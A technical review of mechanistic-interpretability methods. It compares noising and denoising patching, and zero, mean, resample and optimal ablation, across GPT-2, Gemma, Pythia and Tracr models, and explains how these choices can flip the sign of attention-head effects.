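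Chen and colleagues describe any circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. This can be used to find which edges matter, but not whether they raise or lower the output. Their searches score an edge by how much removing it changes the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, which is never negative. The scheme would classify B in "A and not B" as an AND input, because only noising finds it. It would classify B in the worked example as an ADDER input, because B's effects are equally large under noising and denoising, even though an ADDER is the only one of the three gates whose inputs don't interact. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restates the scheme with explicit 0 and 1 states and still includes no gate in which an active input lowers the output. Heimersheim and Nanda treat heads that consistently hurt performance as an unsolved problem, separate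 from their account of AND and OR.

### How often the two directions disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in a model by average noising effect and again by average denoising effect, then computed the rank correlation between the two orders. This correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
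|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

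The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most informative, because the model and task are the same and only the corrupted prompt differs. The paper attributes the gap to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are. Similar prompts make δ_M and δ_B small, and the bound then keeps the interaction small. The paper gives the same explanation for why an earlier study of gender bias, which changed a single pronoun, found nearly equal effects in both directions.

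Distance may not be the whole explanation for swapped prompts. Suppose a dataset contains one pair in which prompt P is clean and Q is corrupted, and a second pair with the roles reversed. If the swap exchanges the right and wrong answers, the second pair's metric is the negative of the first's. Noising on the first pair and denoising on the second both run the model on P and compare the same two activations. They subtract in opposite orders on metrics of opposite sign, so they give the same number. The interaction on one pair is therefore the negative of the interaction on the other, and the two average to zero for every component, however large they are. (This is an original derivation, not a published result.) Random IOI prompts should contain about as many pairs in one order as in the other. Part of the agreement at 0.919 could therefore come from cancellation, and a component with the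 same average sign under noising and denoising could still have opposite signs on individual pairs. Reporting the interaction's average absolute value would show whether this is happening.

A rank correlation is also an indirect measure of sign agreement, so sign reversals have to be counted head by head. Most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads have effects near zero on IOI, so a tiny change can move one of these heads many places in the ranking or flip its sign without any practical consequence. Two rankings can also differ greatly while every head keeps its sign.

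Models compiled by Tracr hardly show the problem. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use these models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. Tracr stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a variable therefore interacts with the background only if some operation combines it with another variable that also changed, for example by comparing two counts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models and found essentially zero interaction for every component and input in 99 of them. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where the patch changed the output. A method that uses only noising or only denoising could do well on these models and still get signs wrong in GPT-2.

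### Results by head role in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit makes a good test because Wang and colleagues worked out the roles of its 26 heads by other means. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched each of them in both directions on 1,000 prompt pairs, with corrupted prompts that kept the sentence template but used three unrelated names. These are some of the averages, each rounded separately:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
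|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.58 | +0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | +1.21 | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 | +1.08 | +1.06 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | −0.14 | +0.18 | +0.32 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.36 |
| 11.10 | Negative Name Mover | −0.85 | −0.83 | +0.02 |

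Head 9.6 has opposite signs under denoising and noising. In denoising, restoring its clean activation on a corrupted background, where nothing else favours Mary over John, raises Mary's lead over John by 1.09. In noising, overwriting its activation in the intact model also raises that lead, by 0.47. A researcher who used only noising would therefore classify the head as a suppressor, although it is one of the circuit's three Name Movers. It ranks 142nd of 144 heads by noising and second by denoising. Self-repair can produce this reversal if it more than compensates for the loss of the head's contribution.

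The S-Inhibition heads and the heads that feed them show the opposite pattern. Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads detect that John has already appeared and pass on where the name appeared. A prompt with three different names has no repeat to detect, and restoring the clean output of one of these heads has little effect while the others stay corrupted. These heads' denoising effects are close to zero, and nearly all of their noising effect is interaction.

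The two Negative Name Movers, which write against the name they attend to, have negative effects in both directions. Their interactions are positive, so their effects are slightly less negative on the clean background than on the corrupted one. Head 11.2, which Wang and colleagues grouped with the backups, also has a negative effect of about −0.36 in both directions. These three heads therefore look inhibitory under both noising and denoising.

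Of the 26 heads, six have average effects of opposite sign under noising and denoising: 9.6, 9.0, 8.6, 2.2, 0.10 and 0.1. All twelve averages have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. But in most of the six, at least one effect is too small to matter, and only 9.6 has a large effect under both methods. On this evidence, serious reversals are uncommon but can involve a circuit's most important heads.

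The effects also vary a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its average. With 1,000 pairs, the average is precise, but it can't predict the sign of the effect on a particular prompt.

A component's effect can also have the same sign in two backgrounds but the opposite sign in a third. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the Name Movers, head 10.7's noising effect changed from −1.25 to +0.27, so it became supportive, as head 11.2 did.

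### Scoring removal and recovery together

If noising and denoising measure different things, a researcher could require a set of heads to pass both kinds of test. Li, Khargonekar and Shen do this for Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). Their prompts contain long runs of two symbols, such as 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse. They measure how much changing the counts shifts the model's preference between "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct, so a positive effect means only a shift towards "various".

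The paper gives each set of heads two scores. Removal is the share of the count effect that disappears when the heads' outputs are set to zero. Recovery is the share that reappears when those outputs are replaced with their average from the opposite count condition. The paper measures recovery in both directions and averages the two results.

The removal and recovery scores trade off. In three of the four symbol orders they tested, choosing heads for both scores raised recovery by 0.083 to 0.111 and lowered removal by 0.018 to 0.049, compared with a baseline that selected heads by sensitivity alone. In the order with all the Cs first, for example, their twelve heads scored 0.759 on recovery and 0.655 on removal, against 0.648 and 0.704 for the baseline's twelve. Evidently, the heads that are best to delete are not quite the same as those that are best to transplant. But we can't attribute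 all of this difference to the interaction, because the two tests also use different reference values, zero and a mean.

The two recovery directions give a cleaner comparison. If we treat the high-count prompt as clean, then patching high-count averages into the low-count run is denoising, and patching low-count averages into the high-count run is noising. For the chosen heads, the two scores differ by at most about 0.05 in any symbol order. This is weak evidence about heads in general, because the search favoured sets of heads that did well in both directions.

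Averaging the noising and denoising scores is risky when looking for suppressors. The recovery score is 1 minus the ratio of the remaining mismatch to the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. In the worked example, that gap is 2. B's denoising effect of +1 leaves a mismatch of 1 and scores 0.5, while its noising effect of −1 leaves a mismatch of 3 and scores −0.5. The average is 0, the same as for a component that does nothing. Li and colleagues warn that the average can hide a weak direction, and they report the directions separately.

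### Remove the interaction or report it

Reporting only denoising effects is the simplest way to remove the interaction, so that a head's score describes that head alone. Denoising effects exclude the term by definition, but on the IOI task they miss much of the circuit. Noising ranks all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads among the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them there, in 19th position. Using more similar prompts also misses part of the circuit. With swapped names the two rankings nearly agree, but all four Induction heads drop out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which noising ranks second when the corrupted prompt has unrelated names.

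The denoising effect is "pure" in that it excludes the clean background, but it still depends on the corrupted one. Nothing in the four-run formula makes the corrupted prompt more neutral than the clean one. In the worked example, B has no effect independent of A, so no correction could recover a true sign for it.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep the interaction and use it as a diagnostic. They take the idea from epidemiology, where Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that the term, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, can correspond to a real biological process. In one of their examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, but the inflammation leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, because the damage heals once it stops. In another, radiation permanently damages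 the reproductive organs, so infertility follows even after the exposure ends. The effect is entirely interaction in the reflux case and not at all in the radiation case, so the term distinguishes reversible from irreversible damage.

The comparison supports keeping the term, but it covers only part of what happens in a network. For simplicity, Ikram and VanderWeele assume that the exposure never prevents the mediator or the disease, and that the mediator never prevents the disease. These assumptions exclude inhibition, as the AND, OR and ADDER gates do. Their examples show how to interpret an interaction that strengthens a positive effect, but not one that reverses it.

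The interaction is a good test of whether a component's sign depends on the background. It needs one extra run per component and would have immediately revealed this dependence in head 9.6. It is much less useful for explaining why the sign changes, because it reduces the state of the whole background to one number. Induction heads and Negative Name Movers both have positive interactions, yet removing an S-Inhibition head makes induction heads less helpful and Negative Name Movers less harmful. Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers have negative interactions, but this doesn't establish that they stand in for the Name Movers, since three of them have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are there. To tell these cases apart, Vaidvanathan and colleagues needed the circuit map that Wang and colleagues had already made by knocking out groups of heads, and they caution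 that the values will be harder to interpret in models whose functions don't divide so neatly among components.

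## Experiments: the same component under zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

A researcher can isolate the effect of the baseline by holding the component, prompts and metric fixed and changing only the replacement activation. Most studies that do this compare the sizes of effects, often with scores that can't be negative. In a small test from May 2026, however, changing the baseline reversed the sign of an attention head's effect.

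### An induction feature in Gemma-2-2B

The experiment studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B ... A". An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The researcher ran 2,000 synthetic repeated sequences through the model. Feature 15289 showed the largest increase in average activation over matched control sequences.

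To find out which head drives this feature, the researcher ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time. For mean ablation, the reference value was the head's average output over the same test sequences. The published results cover four heads:

| Head | Change in the feature under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | −57% | +7% |
| 12.6 | −12% | +1% |
| 12.0 | −19% | +4% |
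| 12.2 | about 0 | +14% |

These are changes from the clean run, so a fall means the head supports the feature. As a patching effect, head 12.3 scores +57% against zero, which makes it look like the feature's main source, and −7% against its mean, which makes it look like a weak suppressor. Head 12.2 has no effect relative to zero but the largest effect of the four relative to its mean.

The researcher had drafted an explanation in which head 12.3 drives the feature, but dropped it after seeing the second column. In the new interpretation, no single head in the layer drives the feature. Either many heads each contribute a little, or backup heads take over when one is missing.

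The evidence is thin. The percentages come from one run on one layer of one model, using synthetic prompts. Heads in earlier layers also write to the stream that the feature reads, but they were not tested. The researcher did not try resample ablation and reported no margins of error for the mean-ablation results, so the 7% rise could be noise.

### Why a near-zero average does not clear the head

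The second column is weaker evidence against head 12.3 than it seems. The autoencoder reads a feature along the same direction on every prompt. If the readout is also roughly linear, and the mean covers the same prompts and positions as the test, then, as the averaging formulas showed, the average effect of mean ablation is zero for every head, even one responsible for most of the feature's activation.

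The readout isn't fully linear, though, because this autoencoder sets a feature to zero unless it is among the 100 strongest at that position. How much this matters depends on how often the feature is active. Suppose a feature's activation is the sum of a head's contribution and everything else's, or zero if the sum is negative:

| | Clean activation | After zero ablation | After mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
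| Always active: the rest adds 2, the head adds 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 (average 5) | 2 (−60%) | 5 (no change) |
| Active half the time: the rest adds −2, the head adds 0 or 4 | 0 or 2 (average 1) | 0 (−100%) | 0 (−100%) |

In the first row, the head supplies 60% of the feature's average activation and all of its variation, but mean ablation leaves the average unchanged. In the second row, the average contribution is too weak to activate the feature at all, so both methods reveal the head. (The example is original.)

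The Gemma results include a case that resembles each row. The case of feature 15289 and head 12.3 looks like the first row. The second row is closer to the case of head 12.6, where ablating the head reduced a different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both methods. One could check whether feature 15289 is active on nearly all the test sequences. If it is, we should expect mean ablation to give a result near zero whatever head 12.3 does.

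The positions included in the average could also matter. The code excerpt published with the test appears to insert one average vector per head at every position. If that average covers whole sequences but the researcher scored the feature only at the final A, the cancellation no longer has to occur. A result near zero would then mean that head 12.3 contributes about as much to the feature at the final A as it does elsewhere. The head would still be contributing to the feature without detecting the repetition.

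Two more measurements could separate these possibilities. One is the change on each prompt, since in the first row of the example mean ablation turns activations of 4 and 6 into 5 and 5, which leaves their average the same. The other is mean ablation using the average over the matched controls. On the linear account, this gives the head's share of the difference between test and control sequences, which is the difference the researcher used to pick the feature.

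Zero ablation doesn't establish an induction circuit either, because a head that wrote the same vector on every prompt, with or without repeated tokens, could produce the 57% fall. The two columns are compatible. Together they show that head 12.3 contributes heavily to the feature's average level, but not whether it carries any information about repetition.

### Is zero an unnatural activation?

The researcher explained the disagreement differently. Gemma's heads never output exactly zero during training, so the later layers may respond unpredictably to a zero. This is the most common objection to zero ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) also raise it in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, and they prefer mean and resample ablation partly because those keep the model closer to its usual activations.

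How unnatural a value zero is depends on the model and on what counts as natural. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) examined individual coordinates of attention heads' outputs, which the paper calls neurons. Most had roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero, though a minority had their peaks elsewhere. So zero is an ordinary value for a typical coordinate, and close to its mean.

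They also ablated randomly chosen neurons in four models and measured how much accuracy fell. Besides the usual methods, they tried "peak ablation", which sets each neuron to its most common value. The language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time when intact. With half its attention neurons ablated, its accuracy was 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation, 48.0% under zero ablation and 18% to 27% under three kinds of resampling. In an image model, the results of zero, mean and peak ablation did not differ significantly.

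These results weaken the claim that zero ablation is especially disruptive, but a zero vector may still be unlike any real activation. Each coordinate of a head's output may often be near zero, but all of them rarely are at once. For example, a vector of 64 independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 typically has a length of about 8. A mean vector can also lie far from every activation used to compute it. Resampled values come from real activations, but they did the most damage here, probably because they carried information from unrelated text.

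In the Gemma test, a head's average contribution may be enough to explain the gap between zero and mean ablation. Zero ablation removes this contribution and mean ablation keeps it, so the gap can be large even if every later layer responds in an orderly way. To show that unfamiliar activations caused the gap, the researcher would have to find a response that the average contribution can't explain.

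### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson tried to avoid an arbitrary choice of reference value by deriving it from how well the model could have done on the task without the component. This requires the replacement to carry no information about the particular prompt. Zero ablation, mean ablation and independent resampling meet this condition, but patching from a matched corrupted prompt doesn't, because that prompt shares most of its words with the clean one.

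Among all the replacements that meet the condition, optimal ablation uses the constant that changes the model's output least:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the output with a inserted and the original output

No other method that meets the condition can have a lower average loss. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses for fixed values, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

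They compared six methods on the IOI task, applying each to every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small. The second column below gives the rank correlation between each method's losses and those from patching with a corrupted prompt. The third gives the optimal-ablation loss as a percentage of each method's loss, for the median component.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with the corrupted prompt | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss |
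|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation produces about nine times the loss of optimal ablation, resampling nearly six times and mean ablation three times. These factors compare each method with optimal ablation, although the Gemma researcher cites them as evidence that the common methods disagree with each other by factors of three to ten.

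Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. They reason that the other methods and a* delete the same information about the prompt, so any extra loss must come from what the replacement adds. This follows from their definition, which counts only information that varies between prompts. But a constant can still carry information about the task, for example that the next word should be a name. Zero ablation removes this information too, and a researcher studying how the model decides to output a name would attribute the resulting loss to deletion.

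The main limitation for studying inhibition is that the loss measures distance from the model's own output. The loss increases whether removing a head raises Mary's lead from 3.5 to 4.5 or lowers it to 2.5, so a suppressor and a supporter can receive the same score. The factors of three to nine describe differences in size and don't show how often the methods disagree about sign.

A researcher could insert a* as another baseline and record the signed change in the logit difference, which would be a legitimate patching effect. Choosing the constant by its loss on the correct answer, which Li and Janson mention as a common alternative for measuring performance, would be riskier because searching for the most helpful replacement biases the comparison against the component. If "yes" is the right answer on every prompt, the best constant is one that pushes hard towards "yes", and nearly any component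 will look suppressive in comparison. (This argument is also original to this report.)

### Published circuits under different ablations

Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, a set of components they believe performs a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains, called faithfulness. This replaces most of the network's activations with reference values at once, so the choice of reference value can affect the result much more than when ablating one head.

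Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They also retested three published circuits. For IOI, Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the other heads' activations with their means. Switching from means to resampled activations lowered the score. The drop was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated whole heads, but not when they ablated individual connections between components.

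The score also rose as they averaged over more prompts to compute the mean. On the linear account it shouldn't, because the extra noise from averaging over only a few random prompts is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, and should cancel over a dataset. The steady rise therefore points to nonlinearity. It also shows that mean ablation can give measurably different results depending on the sample of prompts.

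A circuit's faithfulness score also shows whether the rest of the network supports or suppresses the answer on balance. At 87%, ablating the rest lowers the logit difference, so the rest supports the answer, whereas a score above 100% means that ablating it raises the logit difference, so the rest suppresses the answer. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. The apparent role of everything outside the circuit reversed because the two tests removed different things, not because of the reference value.

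Miller and colleagues' sports example shows the effect of the reference value more directly. Pythia-2.8B has to name a famous athlete's sport, and the score counts only football, basketball and baseball. When every activation is replaced by its mean, the model is right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing among three sports. When the replacements come from an athlete in another sport, it is right 0% of the time, because those activations encode a specific wrong answer. The published circuit also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original claim, which was about where the model recalls the fact, not about the whole circuit.

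Miller and colleagues found the clearest case in a tiny Tracr model, whose correct mechanism is known in advance. The model computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. Resampling preserves this information, so the connection seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection essential. An earlier benchmark had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested search algorithms based on resampling, so the algorithms scored lower for missing this connection. Once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling and made all three algorithms work on connections, each algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

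Li and Janson found that how well human-made circuits compare with alternatives also depends on the ablation method. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the published IOI circuit had a loss only 29% lower than the published one. Under the other methods, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since people who had studied the mechanism closely probably found most of the parts that matter. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because optimal ablation's constants were tuned as part of the evaluation and could compensate for some of what a circuit lacks.

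### When the methods agree

Changing the reference value doesn't always change the conclusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined circuits for six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. It found that circuits made of heads and MLP layers aren't specific to their task, because ablating another task's circuit harms performance about as much as ablating the task's own. The main experiments used zero ablation. An appendix repeats them with mean ablation, using a separate mean for each token position, computed over the corrupted prompts of the task under test.

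The conclusions held. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 in the main setting. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to find the circuit.

The signs were less stable near zero. The study calculates a specificity gap, which is the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the others. Across five models and two circuit-finding methods, three of the ten average gaps for head-and-MLP circuits changed sign between zero and mean ablation:

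| Model and circuit-finding method | Gap under zero ablation (points) | Gap under mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG | −0.6 | +2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, RelP | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, RelP | −1.0 | +3.5 |

None of these gaps is large, and all ten gaps for neuron circuits stayed positive. A negative gap means only that other circuits did more damage, not that the circuit is inhibitory. Still, the example shows that small effects can change sign even when the correlation is very high.

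Such close agreement may not hold for single heads. The EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP layers and included most of the MLP layers in the model. Removing that much of a network ruins its accuracy almost regardless of what replaces it. When only one head is removed, the choice between replacing its output with zero and replacing it with its usual output can account for most of the measured effect.

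Park and colleagues had the opposite problem, because mean ablation gave them too little contrast. They wanted to know whether the attention heads that emerge when a model learns to reason matter more than heads inherited from the original model. In a pilot, they mean-ablated five heads of each kind in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems. Ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

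Their main experiments used zero ablation instead, and the groups did differ. On AMC, the same model's score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the pilot's, because the pilot had a different starting score and may have used different heads. The contrast could come entirely from the heads' average outputs, so it doesn't show that mean ablation missed a real difference in how the heads respond to each problem.

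Park and colleagues leave resample and optimal ablation to future work. Preferring whichever method separates the groups is risky, because the lack of separation under mean ablation may be the correct result for what that method measures.

One of their results is weak evidence that reasoning heads in particular are inhibitory. In a 7-billion-parameter model, zero-ablating the reasoning heads raised the score on the 2024 AIME, another mathematics competition, from 40.0 to 53.3. But ablating the original model's heads also gave 53.3, and ablating heads from a trivia circuit gave 50.0. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to four more correct answers, and there is no mean-ablation result for comparison.

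### Two operations called zero ablation

Two studies that both report zeroing the same head sometimes disagree because they intervened on different things. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this kind of error while auditing an existing implementation for GPT-2 small.

An attention layer in this model computes a separate vector for each head, then multiplies them all by an output matrix, which mixes them into the residual stream. The faulty code set a head-sized block of the layer's output to zero after this step. This removed part of every head's contribution without fully removing any one head's contribution. The corrected code zeroes the chosen head's vector before the mixing.

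Huang compared the two on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. The metric was the log-probability of the right word. Across all 144 heads, the faulty and corrected effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001.

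Both versions insert zeros, so the result isn't evidence about reference values, but it is a reason to check the code before attributing a disagreement to them. The excerpt published with the Gemma-2-2B test also attaches its intervention to the whole attention layer, while treating the output as if it were still divided by head. The excerpt may be simplified, but a replication should start by confirming where the zeros and means were inserted.

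Huang also found that the corrected ranking was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between two halves of the prompts. This rules out sampling noise as the source of the ranking, but the ranking could still depend on the baseline. At least 5% of randomly drawn groups of five heads had a negative average effect, so zeroing some heads must have made the right word more likely. Huang did not run mean or resample ablation, so we don't know whether those heads would look inhibitory against any other baseline.

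### Is there a correct ablation?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They argue that if a circuit is specified as a set of connections, researchers should test it by ablating connections, and if it is specified at particular token positions, they should ablate at those positions. Other choices, such as the reference value, often have no clearly correct option in their view, because they depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain. They recommend zero ablation to find a circuit that includes the computation that leads the model to output a name, and mean ablation to find the part that then selects the right name.

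In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that a sufficiently clear question always has a correct ablation. For instance, a researcher who asks how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. One of the paper's authors agreed and said this was what they had meant.

They disagreed more about mean ablation. The commenter doubted that anyone would want it except as a way to approximate resampling with less compute. The author answered that resampling takes no more compute, and that a borrowed activation biases the model towards one wrong output. The commenter then explained that the ideal was to resample from every reference prompt in turn and average the resulting scores, which takes more compute. On that view, mean ablation and a single resample both approximate this procedure.

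This distinction can affect the sign of the patching effect. Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the rest of the network, while the commenter's procedure runs the network on each activation and then averages the scores. The two agree if the score is linear in the activation. Suppose instead that the score is the square of a head's output, and that the head outputs 1 on the clean prompt and +2 or −2, equally often, on the reference prompts. The clean score is 1. The mean activation is 0, which scores 0, so the effect under mean ablation is +1. Each resampled activation scores 4, so the average effect under resampling is −3. The phrase "compared with the head's typical behaviour" describes both experiments, so it doesn't determine which is right.

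The reference dataset also needs specifying. Another comment suggested that a mean over ordinary web text should work as well as zero for including the decision to output a name, and the author accepted that the paper's wording had been imprecise. Using this mean is plausible for deciding which parts belong in a circuit, because neither value encodes that decision. It is less safe for determining the sign of a head's effect, because zero and a web-text mean can still give opposite signs, as zero and the mean did in the earlier example of one head with four reference values.

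The commenter's principle therefore holds, but the question must be more specific than it first seems. "Does this head inhibit the answer?" is too vague to select an ablation, so we have to ask something like "Does this head lower the answer's score compared with its average output on web text?" Li and Janson's question about the best performance without a component does select a single constant, but their score measures how much the component matters, not whether it raises or lowers the answer's score.

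## Experiments: the same component under different corrupted prompts

In most patching studies, the reference value comes from a corrupted prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a corrupted prompt as an input modified to add or remove specific information. The researcher therefore sets the baseline by wording the prompt, and that wording determines which components can have any effect.

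Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark. Patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country finds the components that determine which fact the model recalls. Neither comparison can find a component whose activation is the same on both prompts in the pair, even if that component always lowers the logit of "Rome".

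### Corrupting one sentence in several ways

The IOI sentence can be corrupted in many ways. In the clean prompt, the names appear in the order John, Mary, John, and the right answer is Mary, the second name.

| Names in order | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | John | The answer's name and position |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | The answer's name, but not its position |
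| Mary, John, John | Mary | The answer's position, but not its name |
| John, Alice, John | Alice | The answer's name, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | None | Whether a name repeats |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All the names, and whether one repeats |

Heimersheim and Nanda list all of these except "Mary, John, John". They mistakenly describe "Mary, John, Mary" as moving the names without changing their roles. The roles do change in that sentence, and the answer stays in second place.

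Moving the names without changing their roles can make a helpful head look suppressive. Suppose a head's output marks, by position only, which of the first two names the Name Movers should avoid. On the clean prompt, it marks the first name, John. On "Mary, John, John", it marks the second name, which is also John. The head helps on both prompts, and Mary leads by 3 on both.

Noising puts the "avoid the second name" signal into the clean run, where the second name is Mary. Mary's lead falls from 3 to −3, so the patching effect is +6. Denoising puts the "avoid the first name" signal into the corrupted run, where the first name is Mary. Her lead again falls from 3 to −3, but this time the patched run contains the clean activation, so the effect is −6. Normalised recovery would not help, because it divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, which is zero here. (This example is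 original.)

The same head scores +6 in both directions when the corrupted prompt is "John, Mary, Mary". This fits Vaidvanathan and colleagues' finding that noising and denoising agree closely for swapped names.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt to narrow down what each component tracks during exploration, and wide changes to test a finished circuit. A small change also makes a claim of inhibition easier to state. If only the position of the answer differs, a negative effect must come from something the component does with position.

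### Gaussian noise and token replacement

Early work on factual recall corrupted prompts more crudely, by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important words. This needs only one prompt. Taking activations from a real prompt keeps the inputs realistic but, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes, requires a matched counterfactual for every example. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers rarely used noise any more, partly because it sometimes fails to corrupt the answer.

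Zhang and Nanda made the main comparison in 2023, using 500 IOI prompts and GPT-2 small. They corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They denoised one attention head at a time, at every position, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

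| Corruption | Metric | Detected as helpful | Detected as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
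| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

The KL rows measure how much closer a patch brings the output distribution to that of the clean run. (Head 11.10 drops out of one row because token replacement leaves the right answer's probability too low to fall much further.)

Head 0.10 is the anomaly. On clean prompts, it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name has appeared before. Wang and colleagues found that it helps with the task. But when the prompt is corrupted with noise, restoring the head's clean output makes the answer worse. Probability and KL divergence both detect the head as harmful, and its effect on logit difference is also negative, but smaller. With token replacement, no metric detects it as harmful.

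Token replacement doesn't detect the head as helpful either, so the experiment compares a clear negative effect with no detectable effect. Noise detected one head that token replacement missed, head 3.0, which helps by finding repeated names.

### Why noise makes head 0.10 look harmful

Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise breaks the head's normal behaviour because the head reads the noised embedding almost directly. In their plots, the head's attention to the first "John" largely disappears. This explains why the reference value is strange, but not why the effect is negative. If noise merely erased the signal that a name repeats, restoring the signal should help, as long as later heads use it in the usual way. For the effect to be negative, either the noisy output must happen to favour Mary or the later heads must respond abnormally.

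There is evidence that the later heads respond abnormally under noise. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give Mary an average of 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produces the same pattern with the names swapped. Under noise, the Name Movers split their attention, with 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on John.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition heads, which normally direct the Name Movers. When they had corrupted the prompt by token replacement, this recovered the entire logit difference, with a normalised score of 1.04. When they had corrupted it with noise, the score was only 0.49, and the Name Movers' attention stayed abnormal.

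In GPT-2, tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. The first "John" and "Mary" both come before the corrupted word, so the activations at those two names are identical in every run. The remaining damage must therefore reach the final position by some route other than the S-Inhibition heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise sends additional corrupted information to the Name Movers.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it doesn't show what reversed the sign of head 0.10, because the switch from token replacement to noise changed both the reference value and the background. Noising would separate the two, because a researcher could insert the head's noisy output and its token-replacement output into the same clean run. They left noising to future work.

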